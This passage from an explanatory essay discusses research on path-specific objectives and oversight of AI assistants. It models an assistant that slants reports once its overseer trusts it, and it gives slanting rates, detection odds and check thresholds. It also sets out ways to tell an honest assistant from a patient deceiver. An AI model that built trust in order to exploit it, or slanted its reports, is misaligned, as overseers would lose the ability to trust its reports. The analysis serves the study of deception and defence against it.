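The paper illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river, and the agent can push them in. The person's position is the delicate part.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
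|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the task ends | 1 point, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the task ends |
| Push the person | The person falls in, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way, for 10 points. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing seems useless to it and it takes the long way, for 1 point. If the designers had known to subtract 11 points for pushing, the ordinary agent would have scored −1 and the path-specific agent would still have scored 1.

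Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the short way, which the person was no longer blocking. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 after the penalty for pushing. They consider this flexibility an advantage, since the agent adapts to changes it wasn't trying to cause.

The same flexibility is dangerous with trust, because the assistant would have no incentive to raise the overseer's trust but would still exploit any she already had. In the five-report example, a report affects later scores only by changing her trust. Once the objective excludes that effect, the assistant maximises today's score. Like a myopic assistant, it is honest at low trust and slants its reports at middle or high trust.

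Under the path-specific objective, the assistant would slant 3.2 of the five reports on average, compared with 2.6 for the patient assistant, but the overseer would catch at least one slanted report 69% of the time instead of 49%. The method therefore makes deception easier to notice without making it rarer. It also removes a good reason for honesty, because the assistant no longer counts the trust it would lose if she caught it. A minimum check rate above 43% would deal with both problems, but it would also remove the incentive the path-specific objective was meant to address.

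### What "natural" trust would mean

The designers also have to choose the default against which they score the assistant. Honest work changes trust too, so no default leaves trust untouched by the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues describe three options, which would have different consequences for an overseer:

- Her trust stays as it is today. This is simple, but it assumes that she learns nothing from good work. An assistant wouldn't spend a week building a tool that is useful only if she later lets it run unattended.
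- Her trust follows a typical course, such as rising by one level every two months. The assistant can then plan for a normal relationship, provided that the designers know what a normal one looks like.
- Her trust develops as it would under a trustworthy reference policy, such as always reporting honestly. The paper considers this kind of baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to predict how she would respond to reports that nobody wrote.

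The reference policy seems the best choice for trust, because it lets the assistant plan for the trust that honest work would earn. But it doesn't make the assistant honest, because when the assistant considers slanting a report, the calculation uses the level of trust she would later have in the assistant if the report had been accurate.

The recommender experiment tested all three options. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they considered it fair to win loyalty by serving people well. Each option reduced the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended.

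Users' interests still drifted, even when recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Trust may not be stable in this sense, since ordinary good work can make people less watchful.

The designers also have to know the causal structure and estimate the overseer's trust. Over several steps, experiments can't identify path-specific effects without further assumptions, although designers can calculate them in a simulation. The paper's tests used a simple grid-like problem and a small neural network, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would work on a language model.

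The overseer could also lose some useful behaviour. An assistant that gains nothing from her trust has no reason to correct her when she distrusts accurate work, unless its designers reward such corrections separately. Rewarding the assistant for being trusted would give it a reason, but would also reward it for gaining trust it doesn't deserve.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the record

An honest assistant and a patient deceiver can have the same record, so the overseer needs evidence that the two would produce at different rates. One example is a test that an honest assistant always passes and a deceiver passes half the time. If she initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be either, seeing it pass should make her 67% sure that it is honest. Repeating the test may add little, because a deceiver that recognised it as a test once will probably do so again.

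The developers could provide some of this evidence by disclosing that they never based rewards or choices between versions on results across several sessions. She would then have less reason to expect that training taught the assistant to build trust and exploit it, though it could still have a long-term goal that arose in some other way. She could also use Ward and colleagues' method to see whether the assistant stays honest when its honesty can't affect her later trust, but the test only works if the assistant believes this.

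The most practical evidence may be in the reports themselves. Suppose the assistant links every claim to the exact passage that supports it, and this cuts the time to check a report from 30 minutes to 5. The overseer can then check all 20 of a week's reports in 100 minutes. Without the links, checking nine would take four and a half hours. Faster checks make it easier to stay above the 3/7 threshold. But links only help her verify what the assistant included, so she would still have to read parts of the source documents to find out what it left out.

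She could also read the reasoning the assistant writes before replying, as *OpenDeception* did. But both *OpenDeception* and Ward and colleagues tested language models only in separate conversations, not in a relationship where trust grew over many episodes.

An overseer who relies on such evidence has to withhold some trust from an assistant when a perfect record is the only reason to trust it. She loses the most from this caution on work she can't easily check, such as a long legal analysis or a forecast for next year.
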